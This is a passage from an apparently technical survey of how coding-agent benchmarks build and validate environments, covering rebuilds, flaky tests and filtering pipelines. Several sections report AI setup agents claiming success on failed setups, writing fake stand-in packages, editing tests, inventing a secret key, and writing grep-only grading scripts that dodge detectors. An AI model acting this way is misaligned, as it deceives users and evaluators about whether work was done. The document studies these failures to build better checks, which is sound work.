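Each of the seven checks can run in the agent's working container or after a clean rebuild, and the results can differ even when the recipe includes every installation command. An image stores files but not running programs, so a database server that the agent started by hand will not be running in a new container. Graph2Env records services and environment variables separately from its build script and restores them in the new container before it repeats the check.

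Pan and colleagues rebuilt every system's environment without an agent and ignored the systems' reports on their own work. The table divides the failures of three systems by cause.

| System | Failed repositories | Recipe did not build | Tests could not be collected | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph2Env | 38 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| Claude Code | 57 | 22 | 27 | 8 |
| Repo2Run | 115 | 33 | 61 | 21 |

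Graph2Env has so few failed recipes because it does a clean rebuild before accepting a setup, a step Claude Code skipped. Most of Graph2Env's other failures were runs that reached the time or step limit. Repo2Run produces a Dockerfile even if it runs out of steps before it has a working environment, which helps explain its 33 failed recipes.

Graph2Env's 17 collection failures are harder to interpret because most of those environments had passed Graph2Env's own clean rebuild. Both checks collected tests in a fresh container, but Graph2Env looked only in the folders that each project names in its settings, whereas Pan and colleagues' final check searched the whole repository. A stray file that looks like a test could therefore make an environment fail the final check even if all of the project's intended tests load.

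Recipes written by people often fail too. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) tried to build images from 2,000 GitHub repositories with Dockerfiles and succeeded for only 56% of them. Of the Dockerfiles that built, just 2.7% produced a bit-for-bit identical image when built again. Changing the build settings raised this to about 21%.

A benchmark doesn't need identical images, since a new timestamp or a leftover log file won't normally change a test result. But a different library version might, and Solarin found that loosely specified versions were one of the main reasons images differed. So it makes sense to rerun the tests after a rebuild instead of comparing the files.

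### Agents that stop too early

A setup agent usually decides when it has finished, so it may stop before the environment is ready if its final check is weak. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 51 setup tasks for research software. In each task, an agent received a research paper, its code and an almost empty virtual machine. After the agent finished, a hidden program ran a shortened version of one of the paper's experiments and checked for the expected output. A reference setup passed this check on all 51 tasks, so every task was possible.

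Five models made 255 attempts, of which 181 failed. The agent ended 102 of the failed attempts itself, and in most of the others it ran out of time or steps. Of these 102 attempts, the agent reported success in 60 and partial success in 32. All the reports of partial success came from the two weakest models. The three strongest models reported success in every failed attempt that they ended themselves.

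In each of these cases, the three models had run a meaningful check, but it tested the wrong part of the software or was too easy to pass. One task concerned AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's own library, tried it on a toy model and reported success. The hidden program then started the paper's real training script, which stopped because `huggingface_hub`, a package the toy model didn't need, was missing.

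The hidden program first checked for common problems such as missing packages, compilation errors and crashes, and then for the results of the particular experiment. Of the 181 failed environments, 99 passed the first stage and failed only the second, so a general check alone would have missed more than half of the failures.

The agents' instructions, which were to set up the software and run a simple test, may have contributed to this. The agents never saw the hidden check, so one that ran a toy example had arguably followed the instructions. A user who wants a particular experiment to work should probably name it, although DeployBench did not test whether that would help.

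ResearchEnvBench also compares agents' reports with the results of hidden checks. Agents that left uncertain items blank could make fewer false claims than those that reported everything as working. Leaving items blank makes a report more trustworthy but doesn't improve the environment, so the report and the environment need separate scores.

### A separate prosecutor and judge

One remedy is to take the decision away from the agent that did the setup. In Zhou and colleagues' study, two other agents examine each finished container. One, the *prosecutor*, looks for faults and is told to be sceptical.

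1. It identifies the project's language and build system.
2. It reads the record of what the setup agent did.
3. It imports the main dependencies, using the Python installation that the setup agent configured.
4. It tries some of the commands and example scripts in the README.
5. It runs the test suite and compares the results with the setup agent's.
6. It makes specific charges, each with evidence.

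The *judge* then runs one or two commands of its own to check each charge. It dismisses a charge if the evidence doesn't hold up, if the problem concerns an optional package, or if something outside the environment caused it. The setup fails if the judge upholds any charge.

The main advantage over an exit code is that the agents can investigate why something failed. Twelve tests might fail because a compiler is missing, which is a fault in the setup, or because the developers introduced a bug in that commit, in which case the tests would fail even in a perfect environment. Zhou and colleagues count only failures that the setup caused. The import check also gives the prosecutor some evidence about projects with few or no tests.

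The judge examines the prosecutor's charges but doesn't search for new faults. It can reject charges that are too harsh, but it will miss any fault that the prosecutor overlooks.

Both agents also used the same language model as the setup agents in the main comparison, Qwen3.5-Plus, so they may have shared some blind spots. SetupX also has its own checking agent, which runs the project's tests and sorts failures by cause before the setup ends. This is good engineering, but it means that SetupX, unlike the other systems, had already been through a check similar to the final evaluation.

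Cheng and colleagues write the requirements by hand to avoid relying on a model's judgement. (Their benchmark is also called EnvBench but is unrelated to Eliseeva and colleagues'.) An ordinary program checks each requirement, so the same environment should get the same score each time. However, every new repository requires manual work. The quality of the requirements also matters, and 372 of the 2,108 only check whether a file or folder exists in the expected place. DeployBench's hand-written experiments are more demanding, but each covers only one use of the software.

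### When failing tests are acceptable

An environment may still be good if some tests fail, and researchers use very different criteria for success. According to Eliseeva and colleagues, the developers of the setup agent Installamatic count a setup as successful if at least one test passes. SetUpAgent requires 95% of tests to pass. Chen and colleagues have a language model judge whether the test run was complete instead of relying on the exit code. *SWE-Hub* has a separate rule for each language. For Java, the test command must finish and produce a report for each test, while a JavaScript project's test script must run without errors such as a missing module.

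A fixed percentage is convenient but can lead to the wrong verdict. If 80 of a project's 1,000 tests fail on the developers' own machines because of known bugs, a perfect environment passes 92% and misses SetUpAgent's threshold. If every test in another project of the same size passes for the developers, but 30 fail in the new environment because a font is missing, that environment passes 97% and meets the threshold despite the fault.

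Comparing the results with those from a trusted environment is more informative. To test ExecutionAgent, Bouzenia and Pradel chose repositories with published CI logs, which record how many tests passed, failed and were skipped on the developers' own service. If the same 80 tests fail in both environments, there is no reason to suspect the new one. If 30 tests fail only in the new one, the cause should be investigated. This comparison requires the names of the tests, since equal totals can hide different failures. However, many repositories have no such logs, and old logs may no longer be available.

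What counts as success also depends on the environment's purpose. A benchmark that grades code changes can ignore a test that always fails, as long as the tests for the task work. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) built environments for pairs of related pull requests and replayed each from scratch. They kept only the 815 of 2,262 pairs whose relevant tests failed before the developers' change and passed after it. They did not require every other test in the repository to pass.

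Ignoring failures that the environment causes still weakens the benchmark. Suppose that 200 of a project's 300 tests need a database and nobody starts it. Those 200 tests fail both before and after the reference fix, so the benchmark leaves them out of its pass-to-pass tests. The other 100 work normally and the task looks sound, but an agent could break all the code that uses the database and still receive full marks. If an old bug in the project had caused the same failures, the benchmark would have the same gap, but no change to the environment could have fixed it.

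## Setups that pass by faking a dependency or a test

The faults described so far are mistakes, but an agent can also pass a check by faking what it requires. Suppose a project's tests import a package that the agent can't download. Python will import any file or folder with the right name, so the agent can write a *stand-in*. It can see from the tests which functions the stand-in needs and what they should return, and a few lines of code may be enough to make every test pass. The real package is still missing, so the project may fail when someone uses it for anything the tests don't cover.

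An agent's instructions alone can lead it to fake a dependency or a test. If it is told to make the tests pass but cannot install a required package, it can comply only by writing a stand-in for the package or changing the tests.

### Repositories that no agent can set up

Robin Matter of Uppsala University studied this behaviour in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, published in November 2026. Matter built four small repositories, each of which requires a package that the agent has no legitimate way to obtain. One package is on a password-protected private server, and another is on a company's internal network. The third comes only from a vendor, and the fourth is on a server whose security certificate the container doesn't trust. Passing tests in any of these repositories therefore show that the agent faked something, without anyone having to inspect the container.

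Matter first tried Repo2Run with GPT-4o and SetupX with Qwen3.5-Plus, and then two other models. In almost every run, the agents failed to install the package and wrote a stand-in for it. Both systems reported success.

SetupX behaved better when the real component was available. Matter removed a component from each of three real projects, and SetupX recovered all three components from public sources. Matter also gave a fourth project, nonebot2, a test that checks a signature against a secret key missing from the repository. SetupX searched for the key and tried to guess it. It then invented a key, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the test's expected signature.

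### A written rule

Matter wrote a two-sentence rule that forbids stand-ins and tells the agent to report that the environment can't be configured. The table shows how many SetupX runs with Qwen3.5-Plus still faked the package.

| SetupX prompt | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Shortened to about a third | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Shortened, then padded to the original length | not tested | 6 of 8 |

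The rule had some effect. All 16 runs without it faked the package, compared with 15 of the 24 runs with it (p = 0.005). Of the nine runs that obeyed, only five reported the problem, and the other four ran out of steps. The shorter prompt may have helped, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The rule was even less effective in the repository's `CONTRIBUTING.md` file, where 21 of 24 runs broke it. Many agents never opened the file, but when Matter showed it to them at the first step, 9 of 12 runs still faked the package. In a comparison group with the rule in the prompt, all 12 runs faked it, so the earlier result of 15 of 24 may make the rule look more effective than it is.

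Some agents broke the rule even though the logs show they had read it. One mentioned it twice, then wrote the package and described this as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". Another quoted the rule and acknowledged that it should report a failure, but then decided that it was only supplying what the project required.

### A rule with a way to stop

An agent that can't finish a task may need an acceptable way to end it. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models programming problems with faulty tests. The agents hardcoded answers or edited the tests in 23.6% of attempts. This fell to 15.0% when they had a tool for reporting problems, to 9.7% with a written policy against cheating, and to 5.3% with both. Each condition had 360 attempts.

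Matter adapted these measures for MinimalSetupAgent, a simple agent with a command line and a tool for ending the run with an explanation. Each run was limited to 60 steps and 45 minutes. Matter used more realistic versions of two of the impossible repositories, because an agent had said that an earlier version looked like a test. A third repository, atlas, could be set up with a documented script and served as a control.

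Changing the request had no effect. The agent faked the package in all 24 runs when asked to make the tests pass, and in all 24 when asked only to report whether they passed. Matter then tested stronger measures with Qwen3.5-Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, running each model eight times on each impossible repository. The table gives the number of faked setups out of 16.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
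|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| Policy file | 16 | 16 |
| Policy file and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy file that also forbids stand-ins | 14 | 3 |
| The same file and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Direct rule, reporting tool, and a report ends the run | 0 | 0 |

Neither model ever used the reporting tool when it was the only measure. Gomez's original policy mentions fake data but not fake packages, and Qwen3.5-Plus ignored it completely. An explicit ban on stand-ins worked much better, especially when combined with the reporting tool.

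Giving the agent a way to end its run matters, as the results under the direct rule show. The rule was an instruction to stop and explain which dependency the agent could not obtain. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 16 runs, but Qwen3.5-Plus faked the package in three runs and kept trying until the step limit in the other 13. When Qwen3.5-Plus had the reporting tool and submitting a report ended the run, it reported the problem in 15 runs and reached the limit in one.

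The improvement over no measures is far too large to be chance, but the results in the last few rows are too close to rank for Qwen3.5-Plus. Matter did not test the direct rule and reporting tool without the automatic stop, so the effect of the stop alone is unknown. A result of 0 in 16 also doesn't show that the agent never fakes a setup, because an agent that faked 17% of its setups would still have about a one in twenty chance of faking none in 16 runs.

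Giving agents a way to stop could also lead them to give up on setups that are difficult but possible. This did not happen with atlas, which both models set up every time under every measure, but atlas has a script that does the difficult part. Gomez found no drop in success either. Agents solved 50.6% of the problems without the measures and 52.5% with both. This is better evidence, although it comes from programming problems rather than setups.

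### The same remedy in Repo2Run and SetupX

Matter next added the most successful combination to Repo2Run and SetupX, using only Qwen3.5-Plus. In both systems the model normally writes its commands as text, which a program then extracts. MinimalSetupAgent instead uses *native tool calls*, which are structured requests to use tools, made through the model's own interface. The table again gives the number of faked setups out of 16.

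| Version | Repo2Run | SetupX |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 15 | 15 |
| Remedy added to the existing interface | 16 | 7 |
| Remedy with native tool calls | 13 | 0 |
| The same, with MinimalSetupAgent's prompt | 0 | not tested |

In SetupX, all 16 runs ended with a report once every action, including reporting, was a native tool call. The same change did little in Repo2Run, which heavily stresses passing the tests in its original prompt and adds a reminder after every step. Passing the tests is more than Repo2Run's own check requires, since it accepts an environment once pytest can list them. When Matter replaced the prompt and removed the reminder, all 16 runs ended with a report. Matter made both changes at once, and the new prompt was also shorter, so any of these differences could be responsible.

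The same rule text led to between 0 and 16 faked setups, depending on the system it was used in. Anyone who adds such a rule to an existing agent should therefore test it on a few repositories that are impossible to set up.

### Which checks can find a stand-in

A clean rebuild usually can't expose a stand-in. Matter tested every final state in a fresh container without network access, and the stand-ins still passed. Rerunning the recipe usually doesn't expose them either, because the recipe normally includes the commands that create them. A rebuild exposes a stand-in only if the agent failed to record it.

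Comparing the repository's files with the original commit helps detect edited tests. Pan and colleagues did this before accepting a test count, and it would have caught the altered signature in nonebot2. It would miss a fake package that the agent installed in Python's usual package folder, outside the repository.

A model judge is more likely to catch a faked setup if it knows what to look for. A fake package would pass the import check run by Zhou and colleagues' prosecutor, but the prosecutor also reads the setup record, which should contain the command that wrote the package. The prosecutor's instructions include a warning that the setup agent may take shortcuts, but no direction to check where each package came from. SetupX has its own checking agent, but Matter found that SetupX still marked most faked setups as successful.

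A check of the final environment could look for stand-ins by comparing each installed package with the public package of the same name, if one exists. It would also flag genuine private packages, so a person would have to review the results. Matter recommends research on detecting stand-ins in the final environment but did not test a method.

Evaluators can also give the agent less reason to cheat. Patel and colleagues told their setup agent to expect failing tests and never try to make them pass, because some of the test files came from a later commit and were supposed to fail. The agent could finish once the test run had produced a report with at least one test in it. These instructions remove the reason to fake a test result, but a missing import still counts as unfinished work, so even an empty stand-in for the missing module could help the agent finish.

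### Grading scripts that never run the code

When an agent writes the grading script as well as the environment, it can also fake the test. Consider the Django repair that replaced `$` with `\Z` in the username check. The whole grading script could be this line:

`grep -qF '\Z' django/contrib/auth/validators.py`

The command searches the file for `\Z` and returns zero if the string is there. It fails on the original code and passes after the developers' fix, which is all that a simple before-and-after check requires. It never runs Django, so Django doesn't need to be installed. An agent could pass by writing `\Z` in a comment, and a correct fix that used a different regular expression would fail.

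Agents do write checks of this kind. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents write grading programs for 222 tasks without seeing a solution. Some programs that GPT-5.5 wrote in Codex required particular text in the change or a repair in a particular place, and rejected valid fixes before running any code. On the 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agents' programs accepted only 40% of correct solutions on average across 19 models. In the records Yin and colleagues analysed, most wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution, including the reference solution. Testing each program on the reference solution would catch these, but not a program that accepts only that solution.

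### A detector inside the build loop

SWE-Universe uses a language model to detect such scripts while the agent is still working. The detector checks each `evaluation.sh` for signs that it searches source files instead of building or testing the project. If it finds any, the attempt fails immediately and the agent has to write another script. The detector accepts scripts that run either the developers' tests or new tests written by the agent. One accepted script, for the Python library glyphsLib, creates artificial objects and runs the faulty code on them. A rejected script uses `grep` to look for the expected code in a Scala project.

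Chen and colleagues measured the effect on their 320 pull requests. The first column of figures counts every script that failed before the fix and passed after it, and the second leaves out those the detector rejected.

| Model | All scripts | Without rejected scripts | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.62% | 75.62% | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.00% | 77.81% | 7.19 |
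| Qwen-Next-80A3 | 82.50% | 78.44% | 4.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.50% | 69.69% | 2.81 |

For Claude Opus 4.5, 23 of 272 apparently successful scripts were rejected, or about one in twelve. Excluding rejected scripts also changes the top-ranked model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Qwen-Next-80A3, Chen and colleagues' own model.

These figures depend on the detector, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often it is wrong. Any faked setup it misses counts as a success. In their pipeline, Qwen-Next-80A3 both writes the scripts and acts as the detector, so it may miss the kinds of fakes it produces. They also trained it on setups that had passed the detector, which may have taught it to write real tests but could also have taught it to write fakes that the detector misses.

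*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models, describes using an agent to build environments and grading scripts from pull requests. In early runs, the agent often wrote scripts that ran no tests. The developers added fixed search patterns to catch common tricks, such as searching the reference fix for text or ignoring the test command's exit code, but the agent got around these with inline scripts and custom commands. The developers then added a model judge that reads both the script and its execution record. The judge checks that a known test runner started, that the result came from real assertions, and that the outcome differs between the original and repaired code.

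This judge is harder to fool than one that reads only the script, because the execution record can show that no tests ran even if the script hides the text search in another file. About 64,000 environments passed validation, and a later review rated 38,000 of them as high quality. The other 26,000 had various problems, so their number doesn't show how many scripts were fake. *K2-Horizon* doesn't report the judge's accuracy.

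The closest published figures are for a judge with a harder task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, describes an agent that explores SWE-Universe tasks and decides whether the tests match the task description. The agent's best version had a precision of 76% and a recall of 87% against human labels. A judge that only has to decide whether a script runs any tests may well do better.

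Even a perfect judge that sees only the script would miss a fake package, because the script can run the developers' real tests with a standard test runner while those tests import the fake. The judge would also need the record of how the agent built the environment to detect the fake package.

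## Checking each task before and after the real fix

A benchmark task needs an environment where the project's tests run, but the tests must also fail because of the problem in the issue and pass once the developers' own fix is applied. Builders check this by running the tests once without the fix and once with it.

### Two runs and four possible results

The usual procedure is as follows.

1. Start a container with the repository at the commit before the fix.
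2. Apply the test patch and run the tests.
3. Apply the reference fix, recompile if necessary, and run the same tests again.
4. Compare the two results for each test.

| Without the fix | With the fix | Likely meaning | Use in grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The test detects the problem | Fail-to-pass test |
| Passes | Passes | The test covers something the fix leaves alone | Pass-to-pass test |
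| Fails | Fails | The environment lacks something, or the project has another bug | None |
| Passes | Fails | The fix changes behaviour the test expects, or the result varies by chance | None |

A task needs at least one test in the first row, such as `test_kernS` in the SymPy example.

Builders differ on whether the outcomes in the last two rows should disqualify a task. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) checked only the tests in the developers' test patch and discarded a task if any of them failed with the fix in place. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov and colleagues) ran the project's whole test suite before and after the fix and required only one fail-to-pass test, since a full suite often has a few unrelated failures.

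Some published tasks fail this check when somebody repeats it. *Multi-SWE-bench* and a similar benchmark, SWE-PolyBench, together contain 293 Java tasks. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) reports that in some of these the tests passed both with and without the fix, so an agent that changed nothing would have passed. Removing duplicates and tasks without fail-to-pass tests left 250.

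### Tests that fail because they cannot start

A test can also be counted as failing before the fix because it could not run, as in the attrs task, whose tests import a function that only the reference fix creates. Guo and colleagues call this pattern *error2pass* and recommend leaving such tasks out, because an agent would have to guess the function's name.

A nonzero exit code before the fix is some evidence that the tests can detect the problem, but only if they ran. The exit code is also nonzero if a download fails or the container runs out of memory before the tests start. If the run after the fix then passes, the task looks valid even if its tests would have passed without the fix.

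*SWE-Bench++* (2025) keeps these tasks and treats them as requests for new features. Its pipeline runs the tests on the original commit, on that commit with the new tests added, and on the commit with both the new tests and the fix. If the build fails with only the new tests added, the pipeline treats the failure as confirmation that the feature was missing, and uses the new tests that pass after the fix as fail-to-pass tests. The run on the original commit can still show which of the older tests passed.

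In compiled languages, Guo and colleagues' rule would discard many tasks that add a feature, because one unknown function in a test file can stop the whole test program from compiling. A better solution is to tell the coding agent which names the tests use. Badertdinov and colleagues extract those names from the developers' changes, with their parameters and a short description, and store them with each task. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent that writes the task description reads the tests first and must mention any new function or class they need.

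This makes the task fair, but it doesn't supply the evidence missing from the first run. A builder could at least check that the error message includes the name of something the reference fix adds, which would rule out a failed download as the cause.

### A builder that can switch the fix on and off

Many pipelines finish the environment first, then use test runs before and after the real fix as a filter. SWE-Universe (Chen et al.) makes these two runs part of building the environment. The system applies the test patch before the agent starts. The agent can use two tools to switch between the code before and after the fix, and try its grading script on both versions before submitting it.

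After each submission, the system repeats both runs itself. If the script doesn't fail without the fix and pass with it, the agent sees the results and writes a new script.

The agent can also use the two results to work out what went wrong. A script that fails both with and without the fix probably has a broken environment or the wrong test command. One that passes both times probably doesn't run the changed code, or runs a binary compiled before the code was switched.

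The success rate rose from 82.6% to 94%, so the agent could correct about two thirds of its failures once it saw them. Chen and colleagues then ran the builder on roughly a million pull requests linked to issues and obtained 717,122 environments.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a script is accepted by chance. A test that has nothing to do with the issue and fails at random half the time will fail without the fix and pass with it in 25% of submissions. If the agent submits a script containing this test five times, the chance that at least one submission succeeds is 76% (1 − 0.75⁵). The loop therefore needs to run a script again after accepting it.

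### What three identical runs can show

A test is *flaky* if its result changes between runs of the same code. To find such tests, Badertdinov and colleagues ran each candidate task in SWE-rebench V2 three times and kept it only if every test gave the same result each time.

Three runs catch the worst cases but miss many others. If a test fails at random in one run out of ten, the chance that three runs all agree is

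0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.729 + 0.001 = 0.73

The filter therefore misses this test 73% of the time. Getting that figure below 5% would take 29 runs.

Even very rare failures matter when a task has many tests, because an agent must pass all of them. With 100 tests that each fail once in a thousand runs, the chance that a correct fix fails is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

| Number of tests | Random failures per test | Chance that three runs agree | Chance that a correct fix fails |
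|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 73% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 97% | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 9.5% |

The median task in Zhao and colleagues' collection, Scale-SWE, has 68 pass-to-pass tests, and one task in twenty has about 800 or more. If each test failed at random once per thousand runs, a correct fix would fail at least one of 800 tests 55% of the time.

These calculations assume that each test fails independently, so they overestimate how many runs of a large suite will have failures. A brief server fault can make fifty tests fail in the same run.

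Measured rates of intermittent test failure are mostly low, though a few are high. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026) describes running the test suites of 2,162 commits 30 times each to measure their energy use. Only seven commits had occasional failures, but one, from the Maker project, failed in 5 of its 30 runs. At that rate, three runs of the commit would all give the same result about 58% of the time.

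Benchmark tasks have already had some screening. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran 1,929 old evaluations of a self-modifying coding agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They graded each of the agent's changes three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of one core. The three four-core runs disagreed in only two evaluations, both on the same task from Sphinx, a documentation tool. Reducing the processor to a quarter of a core changed the majority verdict only in those two evaluations.

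Instability was more common in DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with tests handwritten by engineers. *Veritas* (2026), which examines how benchmarks grade their tasks, reports that the reference solution received inconsistent verdicts over three runs in 3 of 113 tasks. In another four tasks, it did not get a full score.

In SWE-rebench V2, the three-run filter removed 970 of 33,049 tasks, but it very likely missed some flaky ones. As a rough estimate, if each flaky task gave a different result in one run out of ten, the filter would have caught 27% of them and left about 2,600. If each gave a different result half the time, it would have left only about 320. The actual mix of rates is unknown.

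Repeated runs on one computer also share that computer's peculiarities. In 23 of Ding and colleagues' evaluations, all six runs agreed but contradicted the original verdict. When they repeated the runs on a second computer, seven of these evaluations, all on one Django task, no longer contradicted it. They did not find the cause. A builder will probably learn more from three runs spread over different machines and days than from three in succession.

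Builders can remove some causes of unstable test results. One test may leave behind a file or setting that changes another's result, so the results depend on the order in which the tests run. Zhao and colleagues therefore run them in a fixed order.

Rerunning a failed reference fix until it passes keeps unstable tasks in the collection, whereas requiring identical results filters them out. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline that retries up to ten times. A reference fix that fails half the time is almost certain to pass at least once in ten attempts.

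### From 29.5 million pull requests to 32,079 tasks

The before-and-after check removes far more candidates than the stability filter does. The table tracks SWE-rebench V2's candidates from the first pull requests to the finished tasks.

| Stage | Pull requests | Share kept | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 29,511,758 | | 145,306 |
| Include tests | 8,593,722 | 29% | 101,958 |
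| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 9% | 50,797 |
| From suitable repositories | 583,809 | 72% | 21,692 |
| Have a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7% | 4,006 |
| Have a clear enough issue | 33,049 | 80% | 3,701 |
| Give the same results three times | 32,079 | 97% | 3,617 |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. The early stages take little compute because they need only the recorded history, and they removed 98% of the pull requests before anyone built an image.

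In the fourth stage, Badertdinov and colleagues left out repositories with few stars or few closed issues, using stricter limits for the most popular languages. In those languages, this kept roughly a fifth of the repositories but four fifths of the candidate tasks, so the team needed far fewer setups.

Of the candidates the pipeline tried to run, 93% dropped out at the next stage, the largest loss among them. Failed setups explain much of this, since the agent succeeded with only about 20% of repositories. But if those repositories contributed a proportional share of the candidates, about 117,000 pull requests had a setup that worked for at least one commit, and only about 35% of those became tasks at this stage. The rest presumably dropped out because their commits did not suit the setup or because no test went from failing to passing. The published figures don't separate these causes.

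The earlier SWE-rebench kept a larger share of its candidates, 14% (21,336 of about 153,400). It covered only Python, which made the task easier, and allowed up to three versions of each recipe, which gave more chances to succeed.

Most of the work went into tasks that the pipeline later discarded. It built about 18 images for every task it kept, which took about 49 minutes of machine time at an average of 2.71 minutes per image.

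The images for the 32,079 finished tasks take up 26.36 tebibytes, or about 0.84 gibibytes each. Epoch AI's compressed set of SWE-bench images averages about 0.03 gibibytes per task. Many SWE-bench images can share layers because they come from only 12 repositories. Sharing layers is much harder across 3,617 repositories.

### One setup for many commits

Reusing one setup for several commits can save a builder a lot of work, but old code may not run with new libraries. Large collections reflect different compromises between the two.

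| Collection | Setups per repository | Average tasks per repository |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | One for each minor version, such as 1.2 | 6 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | One | 9 |
| Scale-SWE | Up to ten | 19 |

The last column also depends on how many suitable pull requests each builder started with, so it doesn't show which method is best.

For the first SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues grouped tasks by the version labels in the repository's history and built one environment per group from its latest commit. They reasoned that developers seldom break compatibility within a minor version, and that later commits often include fixes to the installation. The roughly 5% of tasks without a version label each got their own environment.

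Zhao and colleagues chose at most ten pull requests per repository and had an agent build an environment for each. They tested each remaining pull request in the environment built for the one with the closest number, using the number as a rough measure of age. If the tests failed, they discarded the pull request without trying to repair anything.

Reusing environments is also common when tasks come from a few active projects. Lu and colleagues, who make tasks from recorded conversations with coding agents, could reuse an environment from the same repository for 182 of 338 candidate tasks.

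Once a repository has a working recipe, adding more tasks takes little extra work. Badertdinov and colleagues applied their recipes to pull requests that had no linked issue and produced more than 120,000 additional tasks, with descriptions written by a language model. They published the tasks with installation instructions but without prebuilt images.

The before-and-after check makes borrowing an environment reasonably safe, because it removes any task whose main tests don't run there. But it doesn't catch every problem. If a library is too new for an old commit, some tests may fail both before and after the fix and be left off the pass-to-pass list, which weakens the task in the same way as a missing database.

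Reusing an environment across tasks also affects which tasks pass the check. A fix that needs a new library will fail in an environment built from an earlier commit, before the library was added. Collections that reuse environments are therefore likely to contain too few fixes of this kind.

### How a valid task stops working

A task that passed every check can fail a year later. How soon this happens depends partly on whether its creator saved the environment image or only the instructions for building it.

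A stored image contains the same libraries every time, but someone has to keep paying to store it. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) points out that images can also become unavailable unless someone archives them. A build recipe takes up almost no space, but it may stop working when packages move or disappear.

After each successful setup, the first SWE-rebench pipeline saves a list of every installed Python package and its version, so that users can request the same packages later if they still exist. Fu and colleagues warn one of their agents that some dependencies no longer exist and that their addresses now return a "404" error.

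*SkillsInjector* (2026) tried to use SkillsBench, another group's collection of 87 agent tasks, and found that 18 could not run offline in its containers. Some of these tasks had recipes that relied on package servers or toolchain versions that could not be reached reliably. Others needed a live service, such as a paid website or a remote graphics processor.

Rebuilding an image from its recipe can also change the grading slightly, even when the build succeeds. When Ding and colleagues repeated their 1,929 evaluations in rebuilt images, 16 majority verdicts (0.83%) changed. In eight of these cases, pytest also started or finished differently. Ding and colleagues did not isolate the causes.

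A test's result can change even when the image does not, because a container normally takes the date from the computer it runs on. If a test uses a security certificate that expires on 1 January 2027, it will fail for every agent from that day. Giving the tests a fixed date would prevent this.

Rerunning the reference fix before each use of a benchmark can reveal these problems. Two groups that train coding models found the same faulty task in SWE-bench Verified, Django task 10097. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the fault to the way Django cleans up its SQLite database after tests, which is unrelated to the issue. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) lists it as one of two tasks where the reference fix fails the task's tests. No agent can be graded fairly on such a task until someone repairs it.

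### Grading without a network

Switching off the network during grading removes one source of variation and stops an agent's code from downloading the official fix, but it also breaks any test that needs the internet. In Arctic-SWE's offline setup, 9 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had such tests. Some send files to the public test server httpbin.org, and others have Sphinx check whether real web links work. Agents had solved all nine tasks with network access, but every offline attempt ran out of time, so Arctic-SWE leaves them out.

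Ding and colleagues saw the same effect in nine of the 23 evaluations whose verdicts had changed. The tests for two Sphinx tasks request a web address that their containers could not reach.

The alternative is to keep the network and tolerate its faults. Laguna's developers added retries to a task from Lucene, a Java search library, because of network errors. They also found that running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, at large scale can exceed the download limits of public package servers.

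Planning for offline grading from the start is easier than adding it later. Lu and colleagues accept an environment only if it works offline on fresh copies of the repository from both before and after the developers' change. The system must also switch each copy cleanly to the other state. Of 338 candidates, 337 ended up with a passing environment.

A before-and-after check is less reliable when a fix needs a new dependency. Some Go projects download libraries, called modules, when their tests run. To study this in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, Ding and colleagues chose 11 Go tasks whose reference fix changes the required modules. With the network off, the reference fix failed on eight.

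When the modules that the reference fix needs were stored, that fix passed on all 11 tasks, which would satisfy most builders. But Ding and colleagues also tested 15 fixes that the benchmark had already accepted from coding agents, and six of them failed. For a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, agents running three different models had each added a version of a library that the reference fix does not use. Their correct fixes failed because the stored modules did not include that version.

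Ding and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected problems with them, so six out of 15 is not a typical rate. In a random sample, none of 59 accepted Go fixes failed when the network was off.

All six rejected fixes passed again once Ding and colleagues supplied the modules each one required. A harness could do the same by reading the agent's list of dependencies after the agent has finished, downloading them, and running the tests offline. It must not download the project itself, since a later release could contain the official fix.

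## How environment faults change benchmark scores

An environment fault can make a harness reject a correct fix, for example when an offline container lacks a Go library that the agent chose to use. It can also let a wrong fix pass, for example when the tests run against old binaries. A benchmark score therefore reflects both kinds of error as well as the agent's real success rate.

### The score formula

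Suppose an agent truly solves a share *p* of the tasks. The harness wrongly rejects a share *e* of correct answers and wrongly accepts a share *g* of incorrect ones. Correct answers that pass then make up *p*(1 − *e*) of all tasks, and incorrect answers that pass make up (1 − *p*)*g*. The measured score is the sum:

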